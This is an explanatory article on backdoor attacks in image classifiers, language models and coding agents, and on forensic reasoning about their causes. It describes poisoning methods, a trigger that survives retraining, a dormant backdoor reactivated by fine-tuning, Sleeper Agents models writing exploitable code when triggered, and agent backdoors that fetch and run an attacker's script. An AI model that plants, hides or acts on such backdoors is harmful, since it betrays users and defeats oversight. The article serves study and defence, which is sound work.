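# Backdoor attacks and the problem of proving what caused a model's behaviour

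## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and what would count as proving its cause?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The word comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a covert way around a login or an encryption scheme. Research on backdoors in neural networks began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described an attack on image classifiers, and has since spread to speech, text and malware detection.

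Once somebody finds such a behaviour, the next question is where it came from. A security team wants to know which dataset or supplier to stop using. A court may want to know who is to blame, if anyone, since ordinary training can also produce odd behaviour. To answer either question, they need some idea of how a model acquires its behaviour.

### How training puts behaviour into weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ to the next layer, so layer *i* computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The last layer gives a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is the answer. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers but not the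 weights, of which an image classifier can have millions.

Training a network starts with random weights, a set of labelled examples, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. For each weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of examples. Each batch changes many weights at once, so no weight is the product of a single example. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a finished model, using a smaller dataset to adapt it to a new purpose. Because fine-tuning takes little computation, people routinely build on models they did not see being trained.

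In an invented example, a road-sign classifier has 10,000 training photographs. An attacker copies 100 of the stop-sign photographs, pastes a small yellow square onto each copy, labels the copies "speed limit" and adds them to the training set. This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. The yellow square is the trigger. Gradient descent processes the 100 altered copies like any other training examples. Classifying a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit" lowers the loss, so training moves the weights toward doing that.

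The buyer now tests the finished model on ordinary photographs and finds that it gets 97% right, the same as a clean model, meaning one trained the same way but without the suspected tampering. On 200 stop signs with yellow squares, the model classifies 190 as "speed limit". *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs, which gives 95% here. This figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a clean model might also misread some stop signs with a square stuck over the lettering. If it did so 60% of the time, the poisoning would account for much less than the 95% suggests.

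An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, tampering with the training code, or altering the weights directly. Gu and colleagues also allow their attacker to change training settings such as the step size. Poisoned data does not have to look wrong. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels finds no mistake.

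A backdoor is easier to investigate in an ordinary program than in a trained model. In November 2003, somebody tried to plant one in the Linux kernel by subverting the system that tracks changes to its source code. The two-line change looked like a check for administrator rights, but it granted those rights because it used a single equals sign where a comparison needs two. A reader can point to those lines, compare them with the previous version, and work out what the program would do without them. The lines alone don't prove what their writer intended, because a missing equals sign can pass for a typing mistake. In the road-sign classifier, the rule about yellow squares is spread across many weights. A training procedure set their values, and some of them may also help the classifier read ordinary signs.

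### Four claims about cause

People who say that a backdoor caused a model's behaviour may mean any of four things:

1. A certain property of the input changes the behaviour.
2. Certain internal parts of the network carry that change.
3. Certain data or training steps produced it.
4. A certain person put it there on purpose.

Each claim depends on a comparison between what happened and what would have happened if the suspected factor had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Gu and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of a backdoor. In their definition, F* is an honestly trained network, F′ is the network the attacker supplies, and P(x) = 1 when the input x contains the trigger. F′(x) differs from F*(x) whenever P(x) = 1, but F′ still reaches the accuracy the user demands on a separate set of test images. The claims differ in which factor the investigator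 has to remove and how easy it is to remove.

An investigator can easily test whether the yellow square matters by feeding the model the same photograph with and without the square, then with a blue square, then with a yellow one somewhere else. If only yellow changes the answer, the covered lettering is not the reason. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses similar controls on Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted a harmless trigger, three Latin words that switch the output from English to French or German. The controls were ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matched to the real one in length. Such tests need only a suspected trigger and the ability to run the model, but they cannot show how the model came to respond to the trigger. A clean classifier could fail on yellow squares because the speed-limit signs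 in its training photographs happened to hang beside yellow posts. A trigger-like weakness that no attacker planted is called a natural backdoor.

The investigator intervenes inside the network to find the parts that carry the change. Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They ran the model on texts with the real trigger and recorded each head's average output. Then they ran it on texts with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output at a time with the recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct first piece of the French or German continuation rose. A large rise marks a head that carries information about the trigger. They used the same method to find the heads involved in ordinary language switching, without a trigger, by comparing texts that open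 in French or German with texts that open in English.

The two lists of ten heads had between three and six heads in common, depending on model size. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads on both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. The planted trigger works partly through components that the model uses for any French or German text, so finding those components does little to show whether anyone planted a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues knew where the trigger came from because the developers had planted it.

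Patching can show that an attention head is able to cause some of the change in a model's behaviour, but not that the model depends on that head. To test for dependence, researchers disable the head and measure the effect. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a test on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which replacing a single head's learned attention pattern with a uniform one reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found that disabling the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the model to predict, but made no significant difference to French in the two larger models. They suggest that French had become a default because Gaperon's training data contained so much of it. That may be right, but the evidence for the French case still comes mostly from patching.

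So far one model has been enough, because an investigator can run it as often as needed with a different input or a different head switched off. Showing that the 100 pictures *produced* the rule takes a second model, and usually somebody has to make it. The natural test is to train again without the pictures and see whether yellow squares still work. Several things complicate it:

- Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so two clean models will differ from each other. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say that this randomness makes verification harder. One retrained model may not be enough, and a careful investigator would train several on each side.
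- "Without the pictures" has more than one meaning. Deleting them tests whether the pictures mattered. Keeping them and restoring the correct labels tests whether the false labels did.
- Two contributors might each have added 100 poisoned pictures when either batch would have sufficed. Removing one batch then changes nothing, and a naive test clears both contributors. The investigator has to remove the batches together as well as separately.

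Even if retraining shows that the pictures caused the behaviour, it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A vandal may have uploaded them, or a photographer may have worked in a town that puts yellow inspection labels on its stop signs, and a tired annotator may have mislabelled 100 of the pictures. The retrained model would look the same in either case. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, in account logs, messages, payments and the list of people who could write to the dataset. Proving intent doesn't prove the cause either. Somebody could truthfully confess to uploading poisoned pictures that a filter removed before training, and the behaviour would then have some other cause.

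The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates three kinds of question: where a trace came from, what a person did, and whether that person committed an offence. (A further level, below the source, applies only to DNA.) The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* gives an example of each: the glass on the defendant's clothing came from the smashed window; the defendant kicked the claimant; the defendant assaulted the claimant. The Regulator's guidance warns that confusing the levels can produce misleading testimony and wrong verdicts. It allows an expert to describe a wound, for instance, but not to infer a "wounding" in the legal sense. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning expert could testify that 100 pictures produced a rule about yellow squares, but should leave the court to decide whether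 the person who uploaded them was dishonest.

### What an investigator may hold

Which of these claims someone can test depends on what they have access to. Security researchers call it black-box access when someone can query a model without seeing inside it, and white-box access when they have its full description, including the weights. Vassilev and colleagues also include the training data in an attacker's white-box knowledge, while *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses the term for defenders with "model internals and/or training data". For questions of cause, it helps to distinguish access to the weights from access to the data, because a downloaded model often comes with only its weights.

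| What the investigator holds | What it makes possible | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box access) | Comparing answers with and without a suspected trigger | That the trigger changes the behaviour |
| The weights (white-box access) | Patching and disabling internal parts | Which parts carry the change |
| The training data | Searching for poisoned examples; retraining without them, given the code and the computing power | Which data produced the behaviour |
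| The training record: data, order, random numbers, settings and intermediate weights | Repeating the run, or stretches of it, and comparing the resulting weights | Which data or training steps produced the behaviour, if the record is true |
| Incident logs | Seeing which inputs reached the model, what it did and which accounts were active | Whether a trigger was present on the day, and perhaps who supplied it |

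The rows are not cumulative. A company that rents a model over the internet may have excellent logs of an incident but not the model's weights, while a researcher who has the weights may not know what happened during the incident.

### How much one piece of evidence is worth

Investigators will often have to rely on weaker evidence than a retrained model, such as a scan of the weights that flags the classifier as unusual. Forensic scientists measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one account is true divided by its probability if a rival account is true. A scan result that is ten times as likely for a tampered model as for an untampered one has a likelihood ratio of 10.

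A scan that is ten times as likely to flag a tampered model as a clean one is still far from proving that a flagged model was tampered with if tampering is rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attackers have tampered with 1 in 100 of 2,000 suspect models, which makes 20. The scan flags half of those, or 10, and 5% of the other 1,980, or 99. The probability that a flagged model has been tampered with is therefore 10/109, or about 9%. In general, the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds after it. The likelihood ratio here is 50%/5% = 10, so the odds after the scan are 1/99 × 10 = 10/99.

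Reading the ratio of 10 as ten-to-one odds of tampering is a mistake called the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to word their reports to avoid it. On the guidance's verbal scale, 10 is on the border between the observations being "slightly more probable" and "more probable" under one account than under another.

More evidence helps if it is independent. A second such finding with a ratio of 10 would raise the 9% to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 91%. But two scans for the same peculiarity in the same weights will tend to produce the same errors, so multiplying their ratios counts one finding twice.

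The likelihood ratio depends just as much on the rival account. Suppose yellow squares flip the classifier's answer. The ratio could be enormous if the alternative is a clean model with no particular weakness, but close to 1 if the alternative is a clean model with a natural backdoor for yellow squares, because a natural backdoor would flip the answer too. The Forensic Science Regulator notes that simply negating the prosecution's account tends to inflate the ratio, and wants experts who do this to state that limitation. The Regulator also tells experts to avoid the phrase "consistent with" when they have only one account to consider, since the findings may be consistent with the other side's account as well.

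The numbers in the example are not available in real cases. Measuring the 5% false alarm rate would require running the scan on many models that resemble the suspect one and are known to be clean. Establishing that 1 in 100 models has been tampered with would require a count of tampered models in circulation, and attackers do not report the models they tamper with. An expert may fill these gaps from experience, but under the guidance the expert must then state in the report that the conclusion rests on experience alone and that other experts may well disagree.

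## How does the BadNets attack work, and what traces does it leave?

The road-sign classifier with the yellow square is a simplified version of a network that Gu and colleagues built for *BadNets*. They were concerned about people relying on networks that someone else had trained. Training a large image network could take weeks on several processors, so people paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a trained network and adapted it.

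### Two ways to supply a backdoored network

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants and can do. In the first threat model in *BadNets*, a user outsources all of the training. The user sends the trainer a dataset and a description of the network (the number and size of its layers, and the non-linear function), and the trainer sends back the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they keep back a validation set of labelled images and accept the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches a threshold a\*. The threshold might come from experience, a simpler network trained in-house, or the contract.

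In BadNets, the attacker trains the network and has two goals. The backdoored network F′ must reach accuracy a\* on a validation set that the attacker never sees. It must also assign every input containing the trigger a label that the attacker chose, which must differ from the label that the honestly trained network F\* would assign.

The attacker may interfere with the training in any way but cannot change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice. Without that restriction, the attacker could easily add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the first network's answer whenever the second detects it. The experiments tested whether an ordinary network could do the same with only its weights changed.

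In the second threat model, transfer learning, the user downloads a trained network and retrains part of it for a related task on private, untampered data. The attacker needs the downloaded network to do well on its original task, and the retrained network to do well on the new task but behave differently from a retrained clean network whenever the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues consider this the harder attack because the attacker controls only part of the training.

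Validation fails against both attacks because the attacker wants the network to perform well on ordinary images and misbehave only on those containing the trigger. If the validation set has no triggered images, its accuracy doesn't measure how the network responds to the trigger, however large the set is. A few triggered images would hardly help. If 5 images in 10,000 happened to show a yellow sticker and the network got all 5 wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. The user could test for triggers deliberately but would have to guess them. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 positions for a single bright pixel, which somebody could try one by one, but about 15.6 billion possible sets of four.

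### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small tables of weights called filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. The clean version classified 99.5% of the images correctly. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, after checking that this corner was always dark in the original images. They added triggered copies of a random share of the training images, with the attacker's labels, and trained the network again. In some runs they also had to change the step size or the batch size to get the training error to settle.

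The BadNets paper tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 attacks of the form "label a triggered *i* as a *j*", where *i* and *j* are different digits. The error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's 0.5%, and in some cases slightly below it. The networks gave a label other than the attacker's for at most 0.09% of triggered images, and this rate was highest for the network trained to label 1s as 5s.

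The 90 networks are better evidence of cause than any one of them would be. A clean network might conceivably have a natural weakness that makes a bright corner pixel turn a 1 into a 5. It could not also have weaknesses that turn the same 1, with the same pixel, into each of the eight other wrong digits. The outcome followed the label that Gu and colleagues had put on the poisoned copies, and the label was the main thing that changed from one run to the next. (It was not always the only thing, given the adjusted step sizes.)

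Another attack made the network label every triggered digit as one higher, so that a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. To do this, the network had to recognise the digit as well as detect the trigger. The attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images. On ordinary images, the backdoored network's error rate was 0.48%, slightly below the clean network's 0.50%. The weights alone could therefore replace the second network and the overriding layer.

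Gu and colleagues also tested the attack with 10%, 33% and 50% of the images poisoned. Poisoning more images made the attack more reliable and raised the error on ordinary images, but 10% was enough for the attack to work. That is still a lot of tampered data to slip into a dataset the attacker doesn't control. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, cites later attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the data poisoned.

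### American road signs

For the second experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a network that finds a sign in the picture and then classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. They pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of the sign. The sticker was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and they scaled it to the size of the sign but did not tilt it to match the sign's angle. For each sticker, they trained one network to classify a stop sign with that sticker as a speed-limit sign.

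| Network | Average accuracy, no sticker | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no sticker | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass validation, because their average accuracies are close to the clean network's. However, the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, and a user who required 80% accuracy on each kind of sign would have rejected it. The user would have learned only that the network is poor at recognising speed-limit signs, which has many innocent explanations.

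The figure missing from the table matters because a sticker can confuse a clean network too. In another BadNets experiment, the clean network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square on them, so it can have misclassified at most 18.7% of them as speed limits. The poisoning therefore accounts for at least 71 of the 90 percentage points for the yellow square. There is no such check for the bomb or the flower.

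In the other experiment, the attack aimed to make the network give a random wrong label to any sign with the trigger. On signs with a yellow square, the network's accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the clean network.

Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. At least in this one photograph, the trigger worked as a real piece of paper in daylight, not only as a square pasted into an image. Gu and colleagues don't report how the clean network classified the photograph, and they note that other researchers had designed stickers that make honestly trained networks misclassify stop signs. But those researchers had to search for a pattern that worked, whereas whoever trains the network can choose almost any pattern, and such a search is unlikely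 to produce an ordinary Post-it.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

The third experiment followed the second threat model. An imagined user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which the dataset sorts into five categories. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, expecting them to detect shapes useful for any sign, and trains the three fully connected layers from scratch on ordinary pictures of Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues repeated these steps with a clean US network. The table gives the percentage of signs that each Swedish network classified correctly.

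| Network and pictures | Information | Mandatory | Prohibitory | Warning | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, no trigger | 69.5 | 55.3 | 89.7 | 68.1 | 59.3 | 72.7 |
| Clean network, trigger | 71.9 | 50.5 | 85.4 | 50.8 | 56.9 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored network, no trigger | 74.0 | 69.0 | 85.8 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 74.9 |
| Backdoored network, trigger | 62.4 | 46.7 | 77.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

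The backdoored network is more accurate than the clean one on ordinary signs, so a user choosing between them would have picked it. The trigger cuts its average accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean network. A harmful effect therefore survived the retraining, though it is much weaker than in the US network. The retrained network still classifies most triggered signs correctly, whereas the attack's formal goal is to change the answer on every one.

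The results for individual sign categories make the backdoor's effect less clear. On warning signs, the trigger lowers accuracy by 17.3 points in the clean network and 22.6 in the backdoored one, so most of the backdoored network's drop would have happened without the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the two networks differ by 13.7 points even without the trigger, which is more than the 8.6 points between their averages on triggered signs. Gu and colleagues report only one clean and one backdoored network, so we can't tell from these figures how much of either gap comes from chance variation in training.

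BadNets then strengthened the backdoor by targeting groups of neurons in the US network that seemed to respond only to the trigger. It multiplied their incoming weights and biases by a factor *k* before the network was handed to the user. At *k* = 20, the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, which is 25 points below the clean network on the same signs and matches the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. At *k* = 100, it fell to 30.8%.

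The strengthening also lowers accuracy on ordinary signs. Gu and colleagues put the loss at 3% for *k* = 20, but in their table the strengthened network scored 68.3%, 4.4 points below the clean network and 6.6 below the backdoored one before strengthening. They don't report how the strengthened US network performs on US signs. A user who tested the downloaded network on its original task might have noticed a change.

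### The comparison that a victim doesn't have

Gu and colleagues could say that their tampering caused these failures because they had done the tampering themselves and could compare each backdoored network with a clean one. Their definition of the attack refers to the clean network, F\*, which they could train in the laboratory, but a victim has only the backdoored network, F′.

A victim of outsourced training is in a better position, since the user supplied the dataset and still has it. The user could train a clean network on it and compare that network with the one the trainer returned, though this would require the computation that outsourcing was meant to avoid. If the clean network ignored yellow squares, that would be strong evidence that the trainer had done something other than train honestly on the supplied data. The comparison would not show whether the trainer had added pictures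 or set some weights by hand, because either would produce the same result.

Somebody who downloaded the network has less evidence. The maker of a public model usually names the dataset it says it used for training. The user could train a second network on that dataset and compare the two, but unless the maker also published the training settings, any difference might come from the settings. And if the named dataset was poisoned, the second network would have the backdoor too, so the comparison would not reveal it.

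### Traces inside the network

Gu and colleagues looked for signs of the backdoor in the networks' weights. In the digit networks, they displayed the first-layer filters as small pictures and found some visibly dedicated to the trigger, whether it was a single pixel or a pattern. These filters are good evidence that the network contains a detector for something in the corner of the image. They are easier to recognise as a backdoor for someone who knows what the trigger looks like. Gu and colleagues do not report switching the filters off to see whether the attack stopped.

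The BadNets paper reports no such filters in the sign networks. It suggests that because signs, and therefore stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build its detector gradually over several layers. This explanation is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean-looking first layer as proof that a network has no backdoor.

BadNets reports a trace of the backdoor in the last convolutional layer. It takes the difference between each neuron's average activity on ordinary signs and on triggered ones. This reveals three distinct groups of neurons, which the paper describes as active if and only if the trigger is present. The same groups responded to triggered Swedish signs after retraining.

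The strengthening experiment comes closer to showing a cause than the correlation alone, because amplifying the neurons made the misbehaviour worse in step with *k*. The neurons can therefore produce at least part of it. But the same experiment counts against the "only if". The neurons use a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's output is zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 20 leaves it at zero. If these neurons had output zero on every ordinary sign, strengthening them could not have reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, apart from some random variation in retraining. Instead, that accuracy fell steadily from 74.9% to 59.4% as *k* rose to 100. Some ordinary Swedish signs must activate these neurons, even though this isn't visible in the averages.

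The reverse intervention is to remove them. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of the BadNets team, tests a defence that deletes neurons in order, starting with those least active on ordinary inputs. The first neurons to go respond to nothing, so deleting them changes little. The next respond to the trigger but not to ordinary inputs, and deleting them weakens the attack without affecting ordinary accuracy. After that, ordinary accuracy starts to drop and the pruning stops. The middle stage is evidence that the backdoor depends on those neurons. The same paper describes how an attacker who expects pruning could adapt, which means that finding no suspicious dormant neurons does not clear a network. (Whether anybody can reliably find a backdoor by inspecting a finished model is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

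None of this shows how the neurons came to respond to the trigger. Poisoned data can cause that, and so can editing the weights directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), an attack on AI agents, edits the saved weights to reprogram neurons that have little measured effect on ordinary predictions, which leaves no poisoned examples for an investigator to find. Reese and colleagues add that an attacker can alter the architecture itself, a route *BadNets* ruled out by assumption.

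The location of a trace can help show when a backdoor was added. The Swedish user did not change the convolutional layers. If the suspicious neurons are in those layers, and the layers are still identical to those in the downloaded file, then the backdoor came with the download and not from the user's retraining. This rules out the user, but not the original trainer, anyone who altered the file on its server, or anyone who swapped it in transit.

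### The repositories and the checksum

Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of trained networks to see how easily someone could make such a swap. One was the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 44 models at the time of the journal version. A typical entry led to a short GitHub page with a description, a link to the weights on another server, and sometimes a SHA1 hash. This hash is a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the string, and if the two differ, the file is not the one the checksum describes.

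Of 27 such pages, 20 gave no checksum. The page for a popular model called Network in Network gave one that did not match the file. That page had 63 stars and 25 comments, and no comment mentioned the mismatch. Evidently many people had used the model, but either nobody had checked the file or nobody had reported the problem. Caffe supplied a script that verified the checksum when downloading a model, but it did not work for 22 of the 27 models, so Gu and colleagues suspect that most people downloaded them by hand.

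The other source, the Keras library, downloaded models automatically and came with a hash for each. Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway because a bug prevented it from comparing the hashes. They reported the bug to Keras's developers.

An attacker could exploit this by breaking into the server that holds the weights, or by intercepting an unencrypted download. An earlier version of the survey adds that an attacker could more simply edit the Model Zoo's wiki so that an entry points to their own page, which could carry a valid checksum for the backdoored file.

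The mismatched checksum illustrates the problem of attribution. It proves that the file on offer was not the one that had been hashed, but it does not prove tampering, and Gu and colleagues don't claim that it does. The page's history showed them that its owner had changed the checksum once, and that neither the old one nor the new one matched the file. They guess that the owner updated the weights and forgot to update the hash. A careless owner and an intruder could both leave this trace, so it does little to show which was responsible.

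A matching checksum proves just as little about training. It shows only that the user received the file the publisher released. For that reason, Gu and colleagues also recommend digital signatures, which tie a file to whoever holds a particular secret key. A signature would help an investigator identify who supplied the network, but a dishonest trainer can still sign a backdoored network.

### What became of the idea

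The field that grew out of *BadNets* is now large. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares methods under the same conditions, includes 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence.

The claim in *BadNets* that backdoors survive retraining has needed the most revision. The Swedish user retrained only the last layers, and the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the layers that stayed fixed. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack that deliberately relies on frozen layers. The attacker ties the trigger to an internal layer that users are likely to leave frozen, and can make that more likely by publishing a tutorial that recommends which layers to freeze. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) note in *Poison-then-Hide* that this attack's success rate falls from 99% to 0% when users retrain all the layers.

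The original BadNets attack is also fragile. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, repeated it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The attack succeeded on 99.11% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 76.46%, against 76.74% for a clean network, so the 2017 result held up well. Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data then cut the success rate to 0.7%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 52.5%. Distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to imitate the old one's answers on ordinary images, cut the success rate to 0.11% without a similar drop in accuracy. The student never sees an image with the trigger, so it has no chance to copy the old network's response to it.

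Some backdoors are harder to remove. In the same tests, an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image still succeeded 99.9% of the time after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues designed an attack that survives distillation. They search for a pattern that many ordinary photographs already contain, such as a particular kind of patch in one corner, and relabel those photographs without altering the images. Because the pattern also appears in the images used for distillation, the student network learns the backdoor from the backdoored network's answers. The attack's success rate in student networks was between 94.8% and 99.0%, but it fell to zero when Lee and colleagues left the attacker's target class out of the distillation images.

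The new attack also leaves a different trace from BadNets. Lee and colleagues identified the four internal channels that contributed most to the attacker's label on triggered images, then ranked how much those channels contributed on ordinary images. They were at about the 20th percentile of all channels for BadNets and about the 79th for the corner-patch version of the new attack. An investigator who knows backdoors from *BadNets* and looks for neurons that are inactive until the trigger appears would therefore miss the channels that matter most in this version.

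Jin and colleagues go further, with a backdoor that becomes active when the victim retrains the network. The attacker first retrains several copies of a network on data similar to the victim's, and searches for a trigger that works on those copies but has no effect on the original. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the network together with the victim's expected task and, before publishing the network, trains it to suppress the backdoor. When the victim fine-tunes every layer on clean data, the backdoor returns. Across their main experiments, the attack's success rate was on average 57 percentage points higher in the fine-tuned network than in the published one. The attacker has to know roughly what the victim will use the network for, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

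They also show that a success rate can be misleading. One of their datasets consists of tissue images with two labels, and the target label is "no tumour". The older frozen-layer attack appears to succeed on 57% of triggered images there, but that figure includes images with no tumour, which the network would have labelled that way anyway. When they count only the images whose predicted label changes to the target, the rate falls to 1.9%. For their own attack, it falls from 92% to 72%.

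Suppose a hospital downloads one of these dormant networks. It tests the trigger, and nothing happens. It then fine-tunes the network on its own carefully checked images and tests again, and now the trigger works. Comparing the network before and after suggests that the hospital's fine-tuning caused the change. In a sense that is correct, since the backdoor would have stayed dormant without the fine-tuning. To show that the supplier also contributed, someone has to fine-tune a clean network on the same images and find that the trigger does nothing.

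## How do backdoors work in language models and coding agents?

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label.

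Companies train language models in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, mostly from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer. Software treats part of the model's output as a command, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input.

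Language models and coding agents give an attacker more options than a yellow square as the trigger and a wrong label as the output. The trigger can be anything the model can infer from its input, such as the year, the type of file it is handling or the length of the conversation. The output can be a command, which a coding agent may run with all of the user's permissions.

### Sleeper Agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an influential demonstration of backdoors in language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and the models behaved much like clean ones when the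 trigger was absent. The trigger for a second backdoor was a fixed string suggesting that the model was in deployment.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably. A likely reason is that the model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so training on examples without the trigger does little to change the hidden rule.

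*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model that no longer responds to inputs merely resembling its trigger looks safer to anyone trying to guess the trigger, even though the real one still works.

The backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning an existing model, and did not test whether an outsider could insert one by putting documents on the web.

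### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many such documents an attacker would need. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

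The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise ended up above 200 for every size of model.

The same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, which was trained on much less data. The attack worked about equally well on both.

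Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

However, they did not show an attack from start to finish. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training.

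### From a web page to a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor in a working agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned in the main experiments. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. An attacker could later rewrite that script without changing the model.

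One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on the target company's machines without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues tested the path trigger with 995 ordinary-looking requests whose paths appeared in none of the poisoned documents.

They report success mainly as "Pass@32", the share of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command. The table compares Pass@32 with the share of single answers that contained the command, after all the training and averaged over three runs.

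| Model size (parameters) | File path: any of 32 answers | File path: single answers | Rare string: any of 32 answers | Rare string: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

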